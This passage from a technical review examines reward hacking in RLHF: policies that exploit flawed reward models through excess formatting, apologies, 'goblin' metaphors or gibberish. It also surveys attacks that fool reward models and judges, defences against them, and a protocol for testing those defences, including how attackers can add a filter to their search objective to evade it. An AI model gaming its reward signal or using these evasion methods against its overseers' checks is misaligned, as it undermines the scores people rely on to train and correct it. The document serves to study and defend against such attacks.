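A more direct test is to train two policies that differ only in their reward model and compare what they write. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) did something close to this in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*. They checked whether reward models score the right answer to a question above the answer to a similar question. For example, one question might ask for the primary colours when mixing paints, and the other for those when mixing light. A standard 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the right answer higher 53.6% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 82.8% for people.

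The researchers trained one chatbot with a standard reward model and another with a reward model trained on such pairs. People rated the chatbots' answers to 500 questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and GPT-4 graded the chatbots' answers to MT-Bench from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Standard reward model | More consistent reward model |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, one turn | 3.44 | 3.89 |
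| MT-Bench, several turns | 2.39 | 3.18 |
| Usefulness | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Relevance | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Factual accuracy | 49.1% | 50.0% |

The difference in usefulness was statistically significant, while relevance and factual accuracy hardly changed. An ordinary accuracy test would have shown little sign of this difference, because the practice raised reward models' accuracy on standard preference pairs by only one point across four datasets, from 75.6% to 76.6%.

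So a weakness in the reward model can carry over to the chatbot. But here the reward model confused two sensible answers, and both chatbots wrote readable text. The better reward model had also learned from an extra kind of example, which may have improved more than its consistency.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimisation to the policy's responses drifting away from the texts the reward model was trained on. Repeatedly correcting the reward model for the current policy's responses, without new preference data, led to a higher final reward than the standard method, under which the policy stopped improving early.

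### What over-optimised policies write now

In recent chat cases, the trained model's output mostly stays readable but develops a habit. Bukharin and colleagues' over-optimised policies, for example, tended to use too much formatting. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores. The policy learned to apologise and kept doing so until training collapsed.

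A released product had a milder version of this problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models began to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, and traces much of this to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward scored outputs that mentioned the creatures higher than other outputs for the same problems. Responses with the personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The habit also spread to responses without the personality, at nearly the same relative rate.

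OpenAI's evidence shows that the score favoured the words and that the trained model used them more. It lacks a second model, trained the same way but without that reward, for comparison. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words even more than its predecessor.

Gibberish has also appeared without an adversary, in training on mathematics problems. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that an ordinary policy learned to fool a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that researchers had fine-tuned to mark answers right or wrong. Most of the tricks were either a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of meaningless text. The judge had done well in ordinary accuracy tests. As training went wrong, its rewards continued to differ from the true results, the policy's accuracy fell, and training eventually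 collapsed. Runs with the judge before fine-tuning and with a rule-based checker remained stable.

This study provides the best evidence here that training on a fooled score can lead a policy to write gibberish. Changing the judge changed the result, and nobody designed the gibberish or replaced the policy's tokens.

Other collapses ended in nearly empty text. When Zhao and colleagues' policy cut its responses down to stock openings, its divergence from the original policy also rose sharply, which did not happen in a healthy run. Gupta and Joshi review a similar case in which 94.26% of outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, training collapsed in five of ten runs, and 88% of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty.

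### Whether to expect gibberish

Ordinary training on a preference reward model seems unlikely to produce gibberish, partly because the policy starts out writing normal sentences. It can raise its score by writing a bit more, adding a heading or flattering the user, and these changes are common enough to appear in the first few batches. A string such as TOMPA's is too rare to appear that early, and the texts between it and a normal answer may score badly, as random tokens did.

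TOMPA's policy produced high-scoring gibberish, but only with no penalty and with its tokens scrambled. A few of the scrambled texts already outscored GPT-5's answers before training, so the policy had some high-scoring examples to learn from. A useful follow-up would train the same policy on the same reward model without scrambling, with and without a penalty, and examine what it writes.

The mathematics results show that a policy can get to gibberish by itself. Right-or-wrong marking may make this easier. Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a hard problem, and the judge rejects seven honest attempts but accepts one line of nonsense. The nonsense gets an advantage of 2.65 under the formula TOMPA uses to compare responses within a group. Its advantage is only 0.38 on an easy problem where the judge also accepts six of the seven honest answers. Training therefore reinforces nonsense most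 when the judge accepts few honest answers. A reward model with a continuous score usually rates some honest answers higher than others, so the policy has other ways to improve.

This explanation would need testing, and it doesn't mean that preference reward models are safe. A long run without a penalty gives the policy more time to drift, and the summaries from 2020 had already become partly garbled with a reward model that scored on a continuous scale.

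Even if a search finds no gibberish that fools a reward model, a policy trained against that model may still learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi mention this happening with a process reward model that withstood gradient-based attacks. The policy may find readable tricks that a search for strange tokens misses.

### What would count as proof

To prove that a fooled score changed a trained model, a tester first needs a specific text, or a kind of text that a reader or a program can recognise. The tester should show that the reward model scores this text above good answers to the same prompts. The tester should also measure how often the original policy writes such text, because something the policy already did could otherwise look like a result of training.

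The tester then trains two copies of the policy with the same prompts, settings and number of updates. One copy uses the fooled reward model. The other uses a version of that reward model that gives the chosen text a low score and leaves other scores unchanged. For example, a program could detect the text and override its score. If the text becomes common only in the first copy's outputs, the fooled score caused the change. A comparison with a different reward model is weaker evidence, because the two reward models will also score many other texts differently.

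The trained policy should write its own answers to new prompts, and people should read a sample of them. A rising training reward isn't enough to show that fooled scores changed the policy, because the reward also rises when answers improve. A high divergence from the starting model isn't enough either, because harmless changes in wording can cause it.

The tester can also calculate a particular string's log-probability under the policy before and after training. A string whose probability rose from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ would still almost never appear in a sample, but the rise would show that training was moving the policy towards it. This check also needs the control copy, because training might make many unusual strings more likely at once.

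Both copies need several runs with different random seeds. If a fooled reward model makes half of all runs collapse, as in the case where five of ten did, a tester who does only three runs has a one in eight chance of seeing no collapse. A tester who gets a negative result should report how many updates each run had, how many responses the policy wrote, and what penalty it trained under, because a text that hasn't appeared after 500 updates may still dominate the policy's responses after 5,000.

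## Defences, and how to test that they hold

A developer who finds that gibberish outscores good answers can start by filtering out suspicious text before it reaches the scoring model, which requires no retraining. The developer can also combine several scoring models or retrain the model on the kind of text that fools it, but both take more computing.

### Filtering by perplexity

Song and colleagues tested how well a perplexity filter would catch their collisions. They used GPT-2, a freely available language model from 2019, to compute the perplexity of real text and of the collisions. For each search method, they found the thresholds that would catch 90% and 80% of the collisions, then measured how much real text each threshold would reject.

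| Search method | Real chat text lost, catching 90% | Real chat text lost, catching 80% | Real news text lost, catching 90% | Real news text lost, catching 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 1.5% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Aggressive | 5.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Regularised aggressive | 76.5% | 65.3% | 52.8% | 35.7% |
| Natural | 93.8% | 86.5% | 59.8% | 37.7% |

If the developer lowers the threshold until the filter rejects 900 of 1,000 aggressive collisions, it will also reject 52 of 1,000 real chat texts, the 5.2% in the table. A reply selector could still work at that rate, because a pool of 20 replies would lose about one and the system could usually show another. The filter probably won't reject real texts at random, though, since slang, rare names and computer code tend to have high perplexity.

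In chat, a perplexity filter that catches 90% of natural collisions also rejects 93.8% of real messages. This is slightly worse than chance, since rejecting 90% of all text at random would catch the same share of collisions and lose only 90% of real messages. The filter does badly because GPT-2 tends to assign higher probability to natural collisions than to real messages. On news text the filter beats chance, but it rejects 59.8% of an article's sentences, which is too many for a usable summariser.

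Each row of the table has its own threshold, but a real system has to use a single one. A threshold that rejects 5.2% of real chat text would probably catch very few natural collisions. Catching 90% of aggressive collisions also gives limited protection, because an attacker can run GPT-2 too and submit only the collisions that pass. Even an attacker who doesn't check has an 88% chance of getting at least one of 20 collisions through, if each has an independent 10% chance.

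The regularised collisions get past the filter because their predictable filler lowers the average. A filter that checked every stretch of ten words separately would still find the meaningless part, but Song and colleagues didn't test this. It would also reject more real text, since one odd name can push a short stretch over the threshold, and it would do little to stop natural collisions.

Another possible defence is a learned filter, a classifier trained to tell human writing from machine-generated text. It might work against an attacker who doesn't know about it, but one who does could add the classifier's output to the search objective. The filter has a more basic problem in best-of-n selection, where a language model writes all the candidates. The classifier would have to learn to separate good machine-written answers from bad ones, which is already the reward model's job.

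### Checking the grammar

Mu and Lim suggest three checks for strings like those they used to fool summary metrics. The simplest is to look for a run of characters that are neither letters nor digits. The second is to parse the summary and the human-written reference into grammatical relations, such as "council" being the subject of "approved", and measure how many relations the two share. The third is to run a program that corrects grammatical errors. They tried the second and third on 100 news articles. They don't define the score from the third check, but a lower one appears to mean better grammar.

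| System | Shared grammatical relations | Error-correction score |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 0.131 | 1.73 |
| Bottom-Up | 0.145 | 1.88 |
| Symbols and broken sentences | 0.168 | 2.64 |
| BART | 0.170 | 2.07 |
| PNBERT | 0.179 | 2.15 |
| T5 | 0.198 | 1.59 |
| SimCLS | 0.202 | 2.17 |

The parsing check fails here. The attack shares more grammatical relations with the references than two real summarisers do, probably because it copies long stretches of the article. The error-correction score ranks the attack last, but it also ranks SimCLS lowest of the real systems, even though SimCLS is the best of them by ROUGE and BERTScore. Mu and Lim warn that both checks may disagree with human judgement.

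These are averages for whole systems. They don't give the share of bad texts a threshold would catch or the share of good ones it would lose, so they can't be compared with the 5.2% for perplexity. The check for runs of symbols takes little compute and would catch the first half of the string, but not the broken sentences. In a chat assistant, it would also flag good answers that contain formulas or code.

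### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each text with several reward models and combines the results. If the models make different mistakes, text that fools one of them should get a poor score from the rest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three rules for combining scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The table shows the results of these rules, and of the median, for invented scores from five models, with one standard deviation as the penalty.

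| Text | Five scores | Average | Median | Lowest | Average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Gibberish that fools one model | 15, −1, −1, 0, −2 | 2.2 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −4.2 |
| Gibberish that fools all five | 6, 7, 5, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

Averaging fails in the second row because one very high score outweighs four low ones. The other rules put the good answer ahead there, but none of them helps in the third row, where the models agree and are all wrong.

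The published scores for TOMPA's gibberish show how easily averaging could fail. Suppose a gibberish text scores 43.78 on the Llama-based model but doesn't fool the Qwen-based model, where it scores −7.94, that model's average for random tokens. The text's average would be 17.92. GPT-5's answers averaged 17.48 and 8.12 on the same two models, or 12.80 overall, so the gibberish would still win. Using the lower of the two scores for each would reverse the result, with −7.94 for the gibberish and 8.12 for GPT-5's answers.

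An ensemble's members must also produce comparable scores, which the preference loss doesn't guarantee. If one of the five models added 100 to all its scores, the lowest score would always come from one of the other four, and the fifth would have no effect. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) added a small training penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair to centre the scores near zero.

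They mainly asked how different an ensemble's members need to be. They pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks. On ordinary test pairs, the 25 were almost equally accurate. At the largest of the three sizes, for instance, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and chat.

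Ranking models from the same pretraining run shared more of their mistakes. When one of them scored an answer highest, the others from that run also tended to overrate it, while models from other runs scored it much lower. Ensembles built from five pretraining runs therefore worked better than ensembles built from five fine-tuning runs, and both worked better than a single model. Using the lowest score in the ensemble did worse overall than the other ways of combining scores, perhaps because a single low score can rule out a good answer.

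Pretraining five language models is far too expensive for most developers. A cheaper approximation would be to combine reward models built on different public language models, such as Llama and Qwen. Scoring each text then takes one run per reward model.

Even the more varied ensembles left some reward hacking, because all their members had learned the same bias. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused stock answer formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why adding members cancels only independent errors. The trained policy converges on whatever is best under the average reward, so it exploits any bias in that average.

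Subtracting disagreement from every response's score would also mostly add noise, because most responses in training are ordinary, and in the simulation by Bukharin and colleagues disagreement was almost unrelated to quality on ordinary responses. A straight-line fit to disagreement would explain about half of the variation in quality on adversarial responses, but only a quarter of 1% on ordinary ones (the squares of the correlations given earlier, −0.70 and −0.05).

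It may be better to use disagreement only to flag responses where it is very high. Bukharin and colleagues used such a cut-off, 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses, to pick out successful attacks, but they didn't test it as a defence. If disagreement on ordinary responses followed a normal distribution, this cut-off would flag about 2.5% of them.

### Retraining on successful attacks

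Bukharin and colleagues used the responses from Adv-RM, their trained attacker, to repair the reward model. They paired each adversarial response with an ordinary one that answered the same prompt and had scored above average on the reward model, and labelled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they attacked the new model, added the pairs from that attack, and trained again. After two rounds their attack no longer worked.

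They then trained policies on the repaired reward model. With real preference data, the policies stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the simulation, the policies' peak quality improved only slightly. So a developer who knows when to stop training would gain little, but few developers know this, because the reward keeps rising after quality starts to fall.

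The repair had little effect on ordinary accuracy. The RewardBench score rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, gaining almost three points on hard chat questions and losing about one on easy ones. The main drawback is the extra computing time. Training an ordinary reward model and then a policy took 224 hours on A100 graphics cards. Each round of Adv-RM added 192 hours for the attacker and 32 for a new reward model, so two rounds tripled the total to 672 hours.

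Nobody checks the labels on the added pairs, which saves money but means some may be wrong. In the attacks on the three leading reward models, people preferred the ordinary response in 79% to 100% of pairs. If the rates were similar here, up to about a fifth of the new pairs could be ties or mistakes. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs also made the trained policies worse. The researchers suspect overfitting, because the adversarial responses are not very varied.

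The two rounds also can't show whether the model would resist a different kind of attack, because the final test used the same kind that supplied the training pairs.

A simpler method, RRM, adds comparisons between a response to the prompt and random responses to other prompts, which supply some of the unrelated text missing from ordinary preference data. Bukharin and colleagues found RRM a strong competitor to Adv-RM, though training with Adv-RM was much more stable. A developer could use both methods.

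### Which training helps against which attack

Tamber and colleagues tested whether training against one attack protects a model from others. For three of their methods, they altered each response once, by a simple edit such as scrambling characters, by a gradient-guided swap, or by inserting an unrelated sentence. They then added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = w × max(0, score of altered text − score of original)²

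If the original response scores 2.0 and the scrambled one scores 2.5, the penalty is 0.25w, where the weight w sets how strong the training is. If the scrambled one scores 1.0, there is no penalty, because the original already scores higher.

Another method, projected gradient descent, keeps the words unchanged but shifts their embeddings slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then trains on the shifted version as well. A fifth method trains the model to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores. The combined method uses all of these methods except the paraphrase one.

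The table gives attack success rates for their 3-billion-parameter reward model at medium training strength. An inserted sentence again counts as a success if it raises the score at all. The last column gives average accuracy on two preference benchmarks.

| Trained against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Fill-in-the-blank swaps | Inserted sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
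| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| Shifted embeddings | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% | 63.3% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% | 62.7% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

Training against gradient-guided swaps also protected well against simple edits, while training against simple edits helped less against gradient-guided swaps. Training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated vulnerability to them but did little against edits. None of the training methods helped much against fill-in-the-blank swaps, and none changed accuracy much.

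The combined method looks like the best choice in this table partly because of the medium strength. When Tamber and colleagues trained against gradient-guided swaps alone with a much larger w, simple edits succeeded 30.3% of the time, gradient-guided swaps 42.0% and fill-in-the-blank swaps 89.7%, all well below the combined method's rates. Accuracy was 62.8%. The remaining weakness was inserted sentences, at 1.04%.

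Even a partial defence can make attacks take more steps. Against the combined model, simple edits needed an average of 276 steps instead of 98, and gradient-guided swaps needed 272 instead of 94.

Training a model to resist one attack can leave it more vulnerable to another. For the reranker, training on inserted sentences cut the success rate of those insertions from 21.1% to 0.20%, but the success rate of gradient-guided swaps rose from 97.9% to 100%. Against the retriever, gradient-guided swaps still succeeded every time after every kind of training, and the combined method only raised the number of steps they took from 16 to 24.

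Training the 3-billion-parameter reward model with the combined method took about nine hours on four H100 graphics cards, or 36 card-hours. Testing one such model against gradient-guided swaps took about 24 card-hours.

### Policies trained on the hardened models

To test how hardening a reward model affects outputs, Tamber and colleagues trained some copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an undefended 8-billion-parameter reward model and others with hardened versions of it. They used two strengths of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Gemini 3 Flash, a general language model, then compared the trained copies' answers to 1,774 prompts, with each pair of answers shown in both orders.

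With the weaker drift penalty, the judge preferred the policy trained with the medium-strength hardened model in 46.3% of comparisons and the policy trained with the undefended model in 42.6%, with the rest tied. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Excluding ties, the hardened model's policy won 52% of comparisons under the weaker penalty and 54% under the stronger one. These differences are statistically significant but small. The policies trained with hardened models also drifted less from the original.

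This is good evidence that hardening a reward model changes what the trained policy writes, probably for the better. The comparison measured only overall preference, so it doesn't show that the policy had learned any particular trick from the undefended model, or that hardening removed one. No human checked the judge's choices, either.

### Teaching a reward model what to ignore

The methods described so far start from known attacks. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, which doesn't need a list of them. A language model first names the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one of those qualities better or worse, and the reward model learns to score the better version higher.

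Crome also teaches the reward model what to ignore. It takes two answers, attaches them to an unrelated question, and labels them a tie, since neither answers it. If one answer is longer or has more headings, the reward model should learn not to reward that. With d as the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

loss = −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. (The published formula has an extra minus sign, which would push the two scores apart.)

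The ties are of limited use against gibberish because they teach the model to give two irrelevant answers the same score, but not to score them below a relevant answer. The model could score both at +9 and the loss would stay at 0.69. The rewritten pairs may supply the missing comparison with a relevant answer when the rewriting makes one answer less relevant. RRM's random responses supply it more directly.

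Crome raised a standard reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5%, compared with 83.5% for RRM. The model was based on Gemma-2-9B-IT and scored each response separately. Srivastava and colleagues also used reWordBench, which applies 23 transformations to RewardBench's texts, such as odd punctuation, paraphrases and irrelevant code. A version of Crome that compares two responses directly beat RRM on 21 of them.

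They then had reward models choose from pools of answers to 2,985 prompts, and GPT-4 compared the choices. With four answers in the pool, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice on 28.1% of prompts and the ordinary reward model's on 13.9%. With 32 answers, the figures were 44.8% and 21.9%. The ratio stayed at about two to one, so Crome's lead grew mainly because there were fewer ties. This does show a change in the output of best-of-n selection. But neither this test nor reWordBench involved gibberish designed to fool the model, because the policy wrote all the answers here and reWordBench uses fixed transformations rather than a search.

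### The missing test against TOMPA

No published work appears to test any of these defences against TOMPA, the attack that produced the strongest evidence that gibberish can outscore good answers. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* leaves defences, including training on TOMPA's examples, to future work.

The results above are a poor guide to what such a test would find. Tamber and colleagues penalise texts that are one alteration away from a normal response, but TOMPA's texts contain no normal response. Adv-RM's attacker generates its text with an ordinary language model and never produces most of the strings TOMPA can reach. A perplexity filter might catch TOMPA's texts, although they repeat the same fragments many times, which lowers their perplexity.

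Tamber and colleagues have released their models, so someone could run TOMPA on the undefended and hardened versions and compare the results. To test whether retraining on TOMPA's examples works, a developer should train on gibberish from one random permutation of the vocabulary and attack with another. If both used the same permutation, the reward model might pass the test just by recognising a few repeated fragments.

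### A test protocol

A test should begin with ordinary text, because a filter that rejects everything stops every attack. The perplexity filter came close to that when it rejected 93.8% of real chat text to catch 90% of natural collisions. The tester should report how many good texts the defence rejects, or how much accuracy the scoring model loses, at the same setting used in the attack tests.

Tests of a defence should assume that the attacker knows about it. Song and colleagues designed their natural collisions with a perplexity filter in mind, and the filter was less effective against these than against their aggressive collisions. If they had reported only the aggressive collisions, they could have concluded that the filter works while wrongly rejecting 5.2% of genuine text. To test a filter, the tester adds the filter's measure to the search objective. For an ensemble, the search should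 raise the combined score, not the score of one member. For a retrained model, the tester has to run a new search on the new weights, because retesting the old strings shows only whether those strings still work.

The attack search used to test a defence needs a large budget. Tamber and colleagues trained a retriever against simple edits, then attacked it with a search that tried 64 versions of a passage at each of up to 128 steps. Only 9.3% of these attacks succeeded, but 78.0% did when the search used 256 versions and 512 steps. A sensible rule is to keep increasing the budget until the success rate levels off, and to publish the rate at each budget. The tester should also run the same search on the undefended model.

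Tests should include at least one kind of attack that the developer didn't use in training. A team that tested its reranker only with inserted sentences would have seen the attack succeed 0.20% of the time and might have concluded that the problem was solved, even though gradient-guided swaps succeeded every time.

The test also needs a control with random text of the same length. The 2020 summariser test had none, which makes its weaker results hard to interpret. But random text can't replace the search for adversarial text, because a tester who tried only random text would have passed the Llama-based reward model that TOMPA fooled.

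People should read a sample of the winning texts beside the texts they beat, without knowing which won, because a model judge may share the weakness the defence was meant to remove. In one attack by Bukharin and colleagues, the success rate was far lower when judged by Llama 3 405B than when judged by people. Readers can also spot winning texts that deserve their scores.

Finally, the tester should record the system's output as well as the score. On held-out preference pairs, the most strongly hardened 8-billion-parameter reward model from Tamber and colleagues had a slightly higher loss than the undefended one (0.158 against 0.157). A developer who went by that figure would have kept the undefended model, but the judge preferred the policies trained on the hardened one. For a reply selector, the tester should record the reply the user would see; for a summariser, the printed summary; for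 best-of-n selection, the winner from a pool that includes good answers; and for training, a sample of new answers from policies trained with and without the defence.
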